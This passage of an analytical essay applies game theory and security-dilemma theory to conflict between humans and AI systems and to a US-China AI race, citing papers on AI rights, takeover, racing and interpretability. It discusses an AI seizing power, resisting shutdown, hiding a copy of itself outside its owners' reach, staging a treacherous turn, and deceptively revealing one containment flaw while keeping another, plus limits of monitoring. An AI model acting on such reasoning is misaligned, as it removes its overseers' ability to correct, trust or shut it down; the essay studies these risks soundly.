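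Only the order of the payoffs matters, and that order depends on assumptions about war. Salib and Goldstein assume that a successful attacker gains a great deal and that attacking is better than waiting to defend. They accept that other assumptions would produce a different game. If a surprise attack destroyed so much that it brought the attacker only 2,500, for instance, neither side would want to attack a peaceful opponent.

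Threats of punishment would not help, because an AI that already expects deletion has nothing more to lose. A simple right not to be deleted might help a little. Suppose that under this right, an AI that submitted to exploitation got 1,500 instead of nothing, and humans got 3,500. The AI would rather submit than fight and get 1,000, and humans would rather exploit it than leave it alone and get 3,000, so there would be peace, though the AI would still be exploited.

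But this peace is fragile. If a one-sided attack brought 3,999 instead of 5,000, the two sides would have only 3,999 to share. Humans would need more than 3,000 and the AI more than 1,000, which together exceed the total. The AI would also have reason to doubt the promise, since humans could gain by revoking the right.

### Replacing one battle with many trades

Salib and Goldstein would instead give AI systems some of the rights that companies already have: to make contracts, own property and sue for wrongful harm (tort). A contract between humans and AIs not to attack each other would be unenforceable, because the winner of a war would leave no court in which to sue. But courts could enforce smaller, ordinary deals, such as one in which an AI designs a vaccine in return for computing time. Property rights would let the AI keep what it earned, and tort rights would discourage people from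 threatening to destroy it unless it worked for less.

In the game, each completed deal gives both sides 3, far less than the 5,000 from a successful attack. But deals can be repeated, and after 1,667 of them each side has 5,001. Mutual trade then becomes an equilibrium, and both sides prefer it to mutual attack, which is still an equilibrium because neither side wants to keep trading with an attacker. The prisoner's dilemma has become an assurance game, in which each side prefers to cooperate if it trusts the other to do so. Salib and Goldstein would therefore grant the rights early, while people could still gain by withholding them, because a gesture is easier to believe when it means giving something up.

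Salib and Goldstein's arithmetic has two weaknesses. They say that if the players valued future gains less, they would generally need more deals, but sometimes no number of deals would be enough. If each deal had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being the last, perhaps because a new government might cancel the AI's rights, the AI could expect about 1,000 deals worth 3,000 in total. It would do better to attack, for a total of 5,000. The model also keeps the attacker's total at 5,000 whenever the attack comes, as if war wiped out all its earlier gains. An AI that had already spent its earnings on its goals would keep the benefit, so it would compare the gains from attacking only with the deals still to come.

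Trade also has to keep benefiting the AI. Salib and Goldstein imagine an AI whose goal is to find prime numbers and that does every job better than people, including maintaining its own computers. It might still hire people for maintenance, because steering repair robots would use computing time it could spend searching for primes. Economists call this comparative advantage, and it can last indefinitely if the AI is short of computer chips, which people can live without. If the AI is short of energy, people compete with it for that energy, and Salib and Goldstein accept that its best move would be to seize the power supply and let people starve.

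They also answer the realist objection that law is irrelevant. Judges, police officers and company managers do not live under anarchy, and the law influences how they treat AI systems. Even if the law could not change anyone's payoffs, it could show each side what the other intended, which matters in an assurance game. This is a good answer for the human side, but whether the AI obeys the law depends on what it would lose by breaking it.

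Salib and Goldstein think their scheme would fail only if the capability gap were very large. The AI would have to either be able to win with almost no losses or risk, before people could even destroy what it wanted, or have no use for human work. At one point they require both conditions, but the first seems enough, because an AI that could conquer people so easily might still want their labour but would no longer have to pay for it.

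The rights could even help an AI reach that point, since it could spend its earnings on weapons or more computing power. Salib and Goldstein would therefore forbid AI systems to improve themselves without human oversight and deny them comprehensive privacy and the right to copy themselves. A court could enforce these rules with fines only while the AI still cared about losing its property and could not take it back.

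As evidence that trade reduces violence, they cite a finding that Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less conflict between the two groups today. The finding is encouraging, but it is limited as a guide to relations between humans and AI systems, because AI systems might be able to replace humans with copies of themselves, and neither community could do that to the other.

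### The cost of conquest

Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, also doubts that a rational AI would choose violence, because it could sell its services and buy what it wanted, while a war would use up resources and might destroy it. He thinks the usual argument for takeover proves too much because it would also apply to people, who already live among billions of others who do not fully share their values and have not violently overthrown them.

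But those billions of people have roughly equal abilities, and most of them live under governments that punish violence. AI systems also cannot currently take the lawful route that Barnett describes, because they cannot own what they earn. His argument works only if they have something like the rights that Salib and Goldstein propose.

Barnett's argument can also fail long before an AI is sure of winning. Suppose a system could achieve 10% of what it wants by lawful means and 90% by conquest, but would get nothing if the conquest failed. If it were indifferent to risk, it would attack once its chance of success exceeded one in nine. If lawful means could get it 60%, it would wait until the chance exceeded two in three. A cautious system would need better odds in both cases. The capability gap at which the argument fails therefore depends on how much the system can get lawfully.

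*Some Economics of Artificial Super Intelligence* is about an acquisitive superintelligence that could prey on people. Its simple model includes three cases in which the superintelligence would hold back, each worse for people than the one before:

- Competition: people can flee to a rival superintelligence, so each one has to limit what it takes.
- Monopoly: people have nowhere to go, but the single superintelligence has an interest in their total output and behaves like a rational autocrat who does not ruin the country.
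- No long-term stake: the superintelligence does not care about future output for its own sake, but people can withhold it, so the superintelligence trades on credit instead of stealing.

Even a purely selfish autocrat would limit taxes if taxing people more made them produce less. Suppose people produce 100 units when untaxed, and one unit less for every percentage point of tax. A 100% tax would bring in nothing, because nobody would work. The autocrat would collect the most with a 50% tax, which brings in half of 50 units, or 25.

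The autocrat's restraint would end once machines could use the same land and energy to produce more than 25 units for it, after subtracting the cost of replacing people. That is a large gap between machines and people, but it doesn't require an all-powerful AI. The monopoly case is a reply to the claim that a takeover must lead to extinction. It isn't an argument against takeover, because it assumes the superintelligence has already taken over and is only deciding how to treat its subjects.

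### When other AI systems would resist

Barnett expects other AI systems to oppose an attacker, as Waltz's theory of balancing would suggest. They would have reason to resist if the attacker's victory would harm their goals and they could not get better terms by joining it. To succeed, they would need to notice the danger in time and be strong enough to stop it. Copies of one model with the same goals would have no such reason to resist each other, and Salib and Goldstein suggest treating them as a single player.

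Timing could be decisive. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model a leading AI that attacks a rival as soon as it can, while the rival prepares a defence. The leader wins if

attack time < lag time + defence time

where the lag is how far the rival's development is behind the leader's. Suppose the rival is 10 days behind and needs 5 days to prepare its defence. An attack that takes 12 days to prepare will succeed, because the defence is not ready until day 15. If the defence takes only one day, it is ready on day 11 and the rival survives. The rival can therefore be just as capable as the leader once it has caught up and still lose because it started later.

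Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein illustrate the method by supposing that lags will probably last months while attacks and defences take days. With the probabilities they choose, which are not meant as a forecast, a single AI wins at least 92% of the time. The model favours the leader by assuming that the leader always attacks and that the two systems cannot bargain. With more than two systems, several weaker ones might also combine against the leader, as Waltz would expect. Still, the model shows that having several AI companies is little protection if the second is months behind and an attack takes a week.

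Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively think that people would be safer with many superintelligences than with one. If one system in ten shared human values, there would be a 10% chance that a single winner shared them, while a large population would almost certainly include some allies. People might also gain influence by joining a coalition, as small states do, although they could die as bystanders if the superintelligences kept fighting each other.

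If the leader defeats everyone else, anarchy ends. Bostrom calls a world with a single decision-making agency at the top a singleton, and that agency could be a world government or an AI. Realists can describe the struggle that leads to a singleton, but the theory of balancing no longer applies once nobody is left to balance against it. Under an AI singleton, the AI would be the higher authority, and how it treated people would depend on its goals and on whether people still had anything to offer it.

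## Testing for a security dilemma

Two parties that both want peace can still end up fighting. The political scientist John Herz named this problem in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). When one state arms for its own safety, its neighbours cannot know that the motive is defensive, so they arm too, and everyone may end up in more danger.

The security dilemma is less common inside a country. As Jervis (1978) points out in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, a person can put bars on the windows or avoid dark streets without alarming anyone but criminals. States often can't protect themselves without threatening others. Between the world wars, Britain needed a navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but that navy could also raid any country's coast and cut off its trade, whatever the British intended.

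Someone who blames a conflict on the security dilemma is claiming that each side would prefer a lasting peace to a successful attack, that the steps each takes for its own safety endanger the other, and that neither trusts the other enough to hold back. The first claim is the easiest to overlook, and if it is false, the conflict has some other cause.

### How much trust peace requires

A small game shows how much depends on trust. Each of two sides can wait or strike. The table gives one side's payoffs, and the other side's are the same with the roles reversed:

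| | The other side waits | The other side strikes |
|---|---|---|
| **You wait** | 4 | 0 |
| **You strike** | 3 | 2 |

This is an assurance game, because each side likes mutual peace best. If p is the probability that the other side will wait, waiting brings 4p on average, while striking brings 3p + 2(1 − p), which is 2 + p. Waiting is better only if 4p is more than 2 + p, so p has to exceed two-thirds. If each side is only 60% sure that the other will wait, both will strike, even though both prefer peace.

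Suppose better defences raise the payoff for waiting while the other side strikes from 0 to 1.5. Waiting then has an expected payoff of 4p + 1.5(1 − p), which is better than striking if p exceeds one-third. Two sides that are each only 60% sure the other will wait would now both wait. If defences raised that payoff above 2, waiting would be better whatever the other side did.

Jervis makes the same point with Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if they all cooperate. A hunter who will starve unless he eats today may chase a passing rabbit, even if he prefers venison and trusts his companions. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain was protected by the sea and could wait to see whether trouble on the Continent was serious. Austria was surrounded by strong powers and could not safely wait, so it claimed a right to interfere in its neighbours' affairs.

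### Telling attack from defence

Security dilemmas are more severe in some periods than in others, even though anarchy is constant. Jervis explains the difference with two variables. One is the offence-defence balance, which favours attackers when it is easier to destroy an enemy's army and take its land than to defend one's own. The balance also affects arms races. Suppose each state can offset a dollar of its rival's new spending with 50 cents. If one state spends $100 million, its rival responds with $50 million, the first state then adds $25 million, and the race dies out before total new spending reaches $200 million. If offsetting a dollar took two dollars, each response would be twice as large as the one before.

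Jervis's other variable is whether a state can tell preparations for attack from preparations for defence. Fixed forts cannot be used to invade anyone, so a state that relies on them shows its neighbours that it is peaceful. An aggressor has to buy offensive weapons, which gives its neighbours warning. Many weapons are ambiguous, though. Anti-aircraft missiles seem defensive, but Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without them to protect its advancing troops.

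Together the variables give four situations:

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack and defence look alike** | Doubly dangerous: even peaceful states act like aggressors | There is a security dilemma, but all may be able to feel safe enough |
| **Attack and defence look different** | No security dilemma, but aggression may pay | Doubly stable |

Leaders' beliefs about the offence-defence balance can matter more than the actual balance. In 1914 most European governments thought that whoever attacked first would win quickly, so they rushed to mobilise. In fact, trenches and machine guns gave defenders an overwhelming advantage. Jervis argues that if the governments had known this, they would have sent their troops to their own trenches and had more time to negotiate.

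No state can reliably defend its cities against nuclear weapons, but Jervis thinks these weapons have much the same effect as a defensive advantage, because an attacker would face destruction in return. This deterrence requires a second-strike capability, meaning that enough weapons would survive a surprise attack to retaliate. A state that shields its own cities therefore threatens others, because with a perfect shield it could attack without fear of retaliation.

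### Rival states

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) applies this theory to the United States and China. It identifies three risks: either country could lose a race to superintelligence, the race could start a war, and people could lose control of the AI. If governments believe that the first country to build superintelligence could dominate the world, each has reason to fear the other's progress, even if both want only to be safe.

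States cannot easily tell whether a rival's AI is meant for attack or defence. Rendall and colleagues note that nobody can count AI capabilities as they count planes or missiles, and that tests of those capabilities are imprecise. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe examine the problem in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a RAND collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). Civilian and military AI are often functionally identical, so inspectors would need access to a state's military and economic secrets to tell them apart. Vaynman and Volpe propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would make military systems recognisable, for example through distinct hardware or verifiable watermarks.

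This would help, but not enough to put AI in the bottom row of the table. A system that everyone recognises as military could still serve either attack or defence, and a civilian research system could design a weapon without belonging to an army.

It is less clear whether AI favours attackers. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argue that the answer can change as both sides invest more. Suppose a program has 100 security flaws, and attackers and defenders independently find the same share of them. Attackers can use only the flaws that defenders have missed. They have about 9 usable flaws if each side finds 10%, 25 if each finds half, 9 again if each finds 90%, and none if both find everything. AI that searches for flaws might therefore help attackers at first and defenders later. The calculation assumes that defenders promptly fix what they find,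 which is much easier when the flaw is in software than when it is, say, a population's lack of immunity to a new virus.

The biggest dispute is about nuclear deterrence. Some analysts fear that superintelligence could locate an enemy's submarines and mobile launchers, or build a perfect missile shield. In the RAND collection, the political scientist James Fearon thinks this is unlikely. A disarming strike would need an enormous number of things to go right on the first attempt, without a prior test. An attacker with an independent 99% chance of destroying each of 100 hidden weapons would have only a 37% chance of destroying them all. The defender could also use decoys, move its weapons at random, or smuggle small bombs into the attacker's country in advance.

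Fearon infers that a state with a huge lead in AI still could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. North Korea's economy is tiny compared with that of the United States, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion.

An AI that took over the enemy's command system might disable every weapon at once, so failures would not be independent. Fearon proposes cutting the system off from outside networks. If the AI could get around this by brainwashing or blackmailing the people in charge, he says he is not sure what anyone could do, though he doubts that nuclear weapons would then be among the five worst problems. His case is therefore strong against an AI that is very good at finding and hitting targets, but much weaker against one that can control people.

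Rendall and colleagues reply that unjustified fears of a first strike could still make states quick to attack in a crisis. Karl Mueller likewise argues in the RAND collection that stability depends on what leaders believe. Their point is consistent with the history of 1914, but it doesn't count against Fearon's analysis. If Fearon is right, convincing leaders that he is would reduce the danger. Fearon also doubts that anyone can usefully define a superintelligence that people cannot yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues answer that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable, as viruses were before modern medicine.

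In the same collection, Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage disagree about whether a faster race would help. Kreps thinks the main danger is a long period in which nobody knows who is ahead, so a faster and more open race could calm fears. Brundage thinks speed makes companies and countries neglect safety. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) suggest making the systems that AI depends on more resilient. In the game above, this would raise the worst payoff, so a state would need less trust in its rival to hold back.

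If Fearon is right, the United States and China are roughly in the top right of Jervis's table. Each finds it hard to tell whether the other is preparing to attack or to defend itself, but can be reasonably safe from conquest without disarming the other.

### Humans and AI systems

Nuclear deterrence is little help against an AI that has no cities to lose, and Fearon says he has no considered views on AI systems that act for themselves. Rendall and colleagues, citing the philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig among others, describe a possible security dilemma between people and an AI that is not yet superintelligent. People fear that the AI will gain the advantage, and the AI anticipates that they may shut it down. Both might have an incentive to strike first even if both would prefer to cooperate. This could happen without the AI feeling fear, as long as it acts on the prospect of shutdown.

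Totschnig regards superintelligence as a political problem more than a technical one. In *The Problem of Superintelligence* (2019), he warns that efforts to control such a system could cause the catastrophe those efforts were meant to prevent.

Salib and Goldstein modeled the same relationship as a prisoner's dilemma, but *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) compares it to an assurance game like the one above. If people mistakenly shut down a cooperative AI, they lose its services, while the AI loses everything.

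Attack and defence are hard to tell apart between people and AIs too. The power to retrain or delete an AI keeps people safe, but it also lets them end whatever the AI is trying to do. An AI that hid a copy of itself on an outside computer would be safer from deletion and also better placed to take over. A few measures are less ambiguous. For example, an owner could store a retired model instead of deleting it, so the AI would lose less by being shut down and would gain no new means of attack. This would do little for an AI with goals it had to achieve soon.

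The argument also assumes that the AI would resist shutdown. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) examines informal and mathematical arguments for this claim and concludes that they need substantial further assumptions and evidence. It adds that the techniques for making systems accept shutdown tend to reduce their performance, so it matters whether systems would otherwise resist. There is no security dilemma if an AI is indifferent to shutdown, because people can keep the ability to shut it down without provoking it.

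### Hidden goals

Realists say that no state can be certain of another's intentions. Many people say similarly that even the makers of an AI system may not know its goals. Training rewards a system's behaviour, and as Rendall and colleagues explain, many different goals can lead to the same behaviour. Advanced systems can also often tell when they are being tested, and sometimes behave differently as a result.

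Good behaviour may be weaker evidence of an AI's intentions than of a state's. A state that plans an invasion usually has to buy weapons and move troops, which peaceful states have less reason to do. Years of restraint are therefore some evidence of peaceful intentions, although, as Jervis points out, a new government may have different ones. A misaligned AI preparing Bostrom's treacherous turn might behave exactly as a well-aligned one would. If both are equally likely to pass a test, a pass doesn't help us distinguish them.

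In other ways, people know far more about an AI than one government knows about another, because they can run the same model thousands of times in invented situations, compare it with earlier versions and record everything that happens inside it.

The uncertainty is also lopsided, because an AI hardly has to guess whether people would shut it down if they found it misaligned. AI companies openly say they want to be able to. A misaligned AI that expects to be discovered may therefore have good reason to resist even if it understands people's intentions perfectly. Better communication, which can end a conflict caused by misunderstanding, might not end this one.

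### Costly signals

A peaceful state can try to prove that it is peaceful. In *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), the political scientist Andrew Kydd explains how states can do this through costly signals, which are gestures that an untrustworthy party would be reluctant to make. His main example is the end of the Cold War, when the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev accepted deep cuts in missiles and in the forces that threatened Western Europe.

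A gesture meant to win trust has to hurt a hostile state more than a peaceful one. Suppose a hostile state gets 5 instead of 3 from striking a side that waits, and its other payoffs are as before. If neither state is trusted, both strike and get 2. A peaceful state that wins trust moves from 2 to 4, while a hostile state moves from 2 to 5 by betraying that trust. The hostile state would therefore accept a larger loss to be trusted, so a gesture that hurt both equally would not show which kind of state had made it. Giving up the tanks needed for an invasion is more convincing, because a peaceful state has no plans to invade and so loses less.

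Rendall and colleagues suggest that states could signal peaceful intentions by sharing research on AI safety. They compare this with the Cold War, when the United States gave the Soviet Union information about devices that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Sharing safety research seems worthwhile, but it is a weak signal by Kydd's standard. As Rendall and colleagues say, no state wants its rivals to lose control of a superintelligence, so even a hostile state would have reason to share.

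An AI could also try to show that it isn't hostile by giving up an advantage that a hostile system would normally keep. For example, it might report a flaw in its own containment that would have let it escape. But a hostile system that knew of two such flaws could report one to win trust.

### Reading a model's internals

People might not have to wait for a signal if they could read an AI's goals directly. Interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside AI models. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one method, developed at Anthropic. The researchers trained one copy of a model to describe internal activity in words and another copy to reconstruct the activity from those words alone. A good reconstruction shows that the description carried information about the activity. When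 the researchers applied the method to Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, they found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so.

A deceptive system would hide that sort of fact. But the method does not directly reward descriptions for being faithful, so a plausible description could still be wrong. The researchers therefore checked their findings by other means.

Such a tool is better at revealing a hostile AI than at clearing a friendly one. Suppose people think an AI has a 40% chance of being hostile. In the original game they would strike, because they wait only if they are more than two-thirds sure that the AI will wait too. They then examine it with a tool that never flags a friendly AI as hostile and catches half of all hostile ones. If the tool doesn't flag the AI, the chance that it is hostile falls to 25%, and people can wait. If the tool catches only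 one hostile AI in five, the chance falls only to about 35%, and they would still strike.

Nobody knows how often tests would catch a capable system that is trying to hide its goals. Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, hopes that the field can demonstrate misalignment but says that "failure to do so tells us little" (quoted in Henry 2026, *Whatever the Odds*).

In December 2026, Lindsey reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from trying to explain models completely and towards safety work that should produce results within 18 months. Tools that translate models' internal activity into text already support some of Anthropic's monitoring, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a main safeguard. Nanda and his colleagues had described a similar shift a year earlier in *A Pragmatic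 Vision for Interpretability*.

The need for such tools is growing because models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning. Lindsey says that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, which leaves less for a human to check. The UK's AI Security Institute warns in its *Technical primer* (2026) that researchers poorly understand the limits of many monitoring methods, and that some of the most useful ones could get worse as AI develops.

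For now, reading a model's internals can give people more evidence about whether an AI is safe to trust, but it cannot settle the question. It also does not reassure the AI. If an AI expected its owners to delete it, their ability to read its thoughts would not weaken its reason to resist and might strengthen it.

### When one side really is hostile

Reassurance works only on a party that would rather have peace. In *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (1997), Charles Glaser describes the spiral of mutual fear as occurring between states "seeking only security". A hostile state that gets a payoff of 5 from striking a side that waits, and 4 from mutual peace, does better by striking even if it is certain that the other side will wait. Convincing it that the other side is peaceful would only show it that an attack was likely to succeed.

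Britain and France made roughly this mistake with Germany in the 1930s. They believed that the First World War had been avoidable and, according to Jervis, were wary of provoking Germany by reacting too strongly to its rearmament. They also expected defence to have the advantage over attack, so restraint seemed safe. If Germany had been content with its position, both sides could have felt secure behind their fortifications. But Hitler wanted conquest, and his army looked for ways to break through such defences.

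The same mistake is possible with AI. A guarantee against deletion would restrain only a system that gathers power out of fear. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* likewise finds that, in its model, an AI that gains more from fighting than from cooperating will fight even if people trust it. Asking what the party would do if it were perfectly safe, as in the substitution test, helps diagnose a particular case.

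Often nobody knows whether a rival is frightened or aggressive, and a government that treats a frightened rival as an aggressor may turn it into one. This uncertainty is a reason to prefer measures that protect one side without threatening the other, because they help in either case. For example, fixing flaws in the software that runs power stations would make people less vulnerable to an AI without endangering an AI that meant no harm. If such defences lowered a hostile party's payoff for a surprise attack from 5 to 3, it would prefer mutual peace, and reassurance would start to work.

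## Testing whether relative gains drive an AI race

States sometimes turn down deals that would benefit them, even when they expect the other side to keep its word. Realists explain this by relative gains. A state fears that its partner will gain more and may one day use that advantage against it. Joseph Grieco made the classic case in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988), arguing that institutionalists had misunderstood how anarchy discourages cooperation. Monitoring can catch cheating, but it doesn't stop one side from gaining more under a deal that both sides keep.

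Suppose an agreement gives state A a payoff of 3 and state B a payoff of 5, while without it each gets 2. If A cared only about its own gain, it would sign. If A instead values an outcome at its own gain minus r times B's gain, signing is worth 3 − 5r to A and refusing is worth 2 − 2r, so A signs only if r is below one-third.

B still wants the deal and could save it by giving A one unit, so that each got 4. A would then sign at any r below 1. Some division would suit both states unless both cared only about the gap between them. Concern for relative gains will therefore often change how states divide a benefit without stopping them from cooperating. Compensation is harder when the benefit is something like scientific knowledge, which B cannot hand back.

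In 1991 the political scientist Robert Powell asked where r comes from. Economists can assume that a monopolist and a firm with many competitors both want profit, and explain the monopolist's higher prices by the different constraints the two face. Powell argued similarly that a state that cares only about its own wealth will worry about a rival's gains if the rival could use them to attack it, and will worry much less if war would cost too much. On this view r measures how easily a lead can turn into a threat. France hardly worries today if Germany gains more from a trade agreement, though it had good reason to worry in the 1930s.

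In *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), Steven Miller argues that the choice between absolute and relative gains obscures more than it reveals, and recommends Powell's work. Miller's example is an arrangement between India and China that preserves the status quo. China keeps what it has, India gets less than it wants, and any resulting goodwill does not change that division.

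In 1991, Duncan Snidal showed that relative gains matter less when more states are involved. Suppose A compares itself with the average of all the other states, and states outside the deal get 2 whether or not A and B sign. With one other state, A signs if r is below one-third, as before. With two others the limit is two-thirds, and with three it is 1. The limit rises because A falls behind B by signing but pulls ahead of every state that did not sign. The effect is weaker if A fears B far more than it fears the others, which is roughly how many American officials think about China.

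Snidal's result would reverse if whoever built advanced AI first could dominate everyone else. A small lead would then matter enormously, and extra competitors wouldn't reduce the worry, because any of them might win. Powell's reasoning also suggests a test for whether relative gains are driving a particular race. A government that wants AI to cure diseases would want it just as soon if no other country existed. But if it is hurrying only because a rival might get there first, it should slow down once the rival can no longer use a lead to gain power over it.

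### The case for a decisive prize

Bostrom's argument for a decisive strategic advantage in *Superintelligence* depends mainly on how quickly AI goes from roughly human ability to superintelligence. In past technology races, the leader was usually a few months to a few years ahead. A rival six months behind would have plenty of time to catch up if the transition took ten years, but the same gap could give the leader a decisive advantage if it took a few weeks, perhaps because AI systems were improving their own successors.

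Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, applied similar reasoning to the United States and China in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expects superintelligence to give "a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons". In a passage quoted in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, he dismisses a safety treaty as fanciful. He argues that if both governments understood AI well enough to fear it, they would also understand what the winner stood to gain, so each would be tempted to break out of the agreement and would expect the other to do so. He adds that treaties have done poorly on climate change, which he considers a much easier problem.

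The same essay quotes Hunter Ash, who argues that nuclear deterrence is not a model for AI. A state can keep nuclear weapons without firing them, but on the pessimists' own view, building a superintelligence is the same act as using it. A state that held back could not then build one in time to retaliate.

A state that falls behind might still have nuclear weapons. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) point out that superintelligence would be militarily decisive only if it arrived as a sudden leap, since rivals could keep pace with gradual progress, and if it could defeat nuclear deterrence. Fearon's analysis of hidden weapons and decoys makes the second condition doubtful, at least for an AI that cannot take over the enemy's chain of command.

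Aschenbrenner's argument is mostly defensive. He argues that America must win to avoid being at China's mercy. Tinnirello's *Offensive realism and the insecure structure of the international system* applies Mearsheimer's branch of realism to AI and global hegemony, and discusses Bostrom's proposal that superintelligence should be developed only for the benefit of all humanity. An offensive realist would expect great powers to ignore that proposal. If dominance is the safest position, a great power would want superintelligence even if no rival were close to having it.

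Defensive realism gives little support to the premise that a rival will pursue advanced AI whatever other states do, because a state that only wants to be safe might stop if others did. Offensive realism supports the premise much better. But even in Mearsheimer's offensive realism, states put survival first, so they too would hesitate if building the system was more likely to destroy them than a rival was to.

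*Against racing to AGI*, by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), is the best collection of objections to the claim that winning an AI race brings a decisive prize. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system at least as good as the most competent people at every cognitive task. They imagine AI progress as a series of numbered levels. A level 30 system might well defeat a level 15 system, but it would not necessarily defeat a level 29 system, so the winner would need a long lead as well as a powerful system.

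A long lead could be hard to keep. Rivals can train models on the outputs of the leader's model, or steal the model itself. Experts generally put AI companies' security at level two or three on a five-level scale, where level five would stop the best-equipped states. Rivals might also sabotage the leader's data centres. And armies need weapons in large numbers, which a clever AI system cannot supply until factories and robots can make them at that scale.

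An intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build better ones, might still produce a long lead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that such fast progress would also make people more likely to lose control of AI, in which case no state would have the advantage. They accept that none of these points is conclusive, and that AI might help companies secure their models. But the objections do show that a state could come first without winning decisively, so anyone arguing for racing needs to estimate the probability of each.

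### Cutting corners to win

If the prize is large enough, competitors may give up safety for speed. The model that most later work builds on comes from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*. It works as follows:

- There are n teams competing to build the first powerful AI.
- Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ. A large μ means that skill matters more than taking risks.
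- Each team chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
- A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team wins safely.

The variable e, which Armstrong and colleagues call enmity, corresponds to a concern for relative gains. At e = 0, a team is just as happy for another team to succeed, so nobody skimps on safety. At e = 1, a team sees a rival's success as being as bad as a disaster.

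Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All then choose the same safety level, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s − s(1 − e), or se, so the cut gains it εse/μ. It also costs the team ε/n, since the team would have won one time in n anyway and now faces a slightly greater risk when it does. The gain and the cost are equal when

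s = μ/(en)

or the teams take full precautions if this comes to more than 1. This is the model's Nash equilibrium.

Under the formula, extra teams are dangerous because each team is less likely to win. A team therefore has less to lose from making its own AI riskier, but skimping on safety still improves its chances by as much as before.

More surprisingly, information can make things worse too. With μ = 2 and e = 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

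| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble. When everyone's capability is public, a close race is dangerous even between strong teams. Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.3 and takes full precautions, a safety level of 1. The runner-up could overtake it by lowering its own safety to just under 0.7, which is far better than losing if e = 1. The leader therefore has to cut its own safety too. It is secure only at 0.3, where the runner-up could not pass it even with no precautions, and the chance of disaster is then 70%.

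However, more teams can reduce the danger if teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team that took big risks. With μ = 10 and e = 1, the risk falls from 1.3% with two teams to 0.5% with five.

The model makes Sarah Kreps's hope that a more open race would calm fears look weaker, at least if openness reveals that the race is close. But the model leaves out the effect of openness on trust. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can make it harder for competitors to build the trust they need to reach an agreement.

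In the model, no team can stay out of the race. The figures above are also for e = 1, which means that losing is as bad as a disaster. A government that would rather lose to a rival than see everyone killed has a lower e, and would take more safety precautions.

### How the risk of disaster changes the game

A simple game adds the choice to hold back. Let winning be worth 100, losing 20, joint restraint 70 and disaster 0. A state that races alone wins unless there is a disaster, and if both race, each has an even chance of winning. The results depend on how dangerous a race is:

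| Risk if one races / both race | Racing alone | Holding back while the rival races | Both racing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% / 20% | 90 | 18 | 48 |
| 40% / 50% | 60 | 12 | 30 |
| 50% / 90% | 50 | 10 | 6 |

At 10% and 20%, each side does better by racing, whatever its rival does. It gets 90 instead of 70 if the rival holds back, and 48 instead of 18 if the rival races. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both race and get 48 each, although joint restraint would have given them 70 each.

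At 40% and 50%, a state should hold back if it expects its rival to hold back, since 70 is more than 60, and race if it expects its rival to race, since 30 is more than 12. This is an assurance game, in which each side will hold back only if it is more than about 64% sure that the other will too.

At 50% and 90%, holding back is better even if the rival races, since 10 is more than 6. Neither state then needs to trust the other.

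If its rival is holding back, a state's decision to race depends on how risky it believes racing alone would be. In this example, it is no longer tempted once that risk passes 30%. If the rival is already racing, the decision depends instead on how much danger the state believes a second racer adds. If the risk were 90% with either one racer or two, joining would be worth 6 and holding back only 2, so even a very dangerous race can be worth joining if staying out does little to make it safer.

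### What the published models assume

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, modelled two countries that can each develop AGI carefully or speed up. Despite the title, they find that it may or may not be a prisoner's dilemma. It is one if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

where A is the value of coming first, B the value of coming second, x the careful country's chance of beating one that speeds up, and c a cost that both pay if either speeds up. With A at 100, B at 20 and x at 10%, speeding up against a careful rival is worth 0.4 × 80, or 32. If the cost is below 32 there is a prisoner's dilemma, and if it is above 32 there is an assurance game.

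In the model, the careful country suffers the full harm, c, as soon as its rival speeds up, so it might as well speed up too. Restraint is therefore never the best reply to a racing rival, however large c becomes. Abraham and colleagues mention a possible extension in which two racers create more danger than one.

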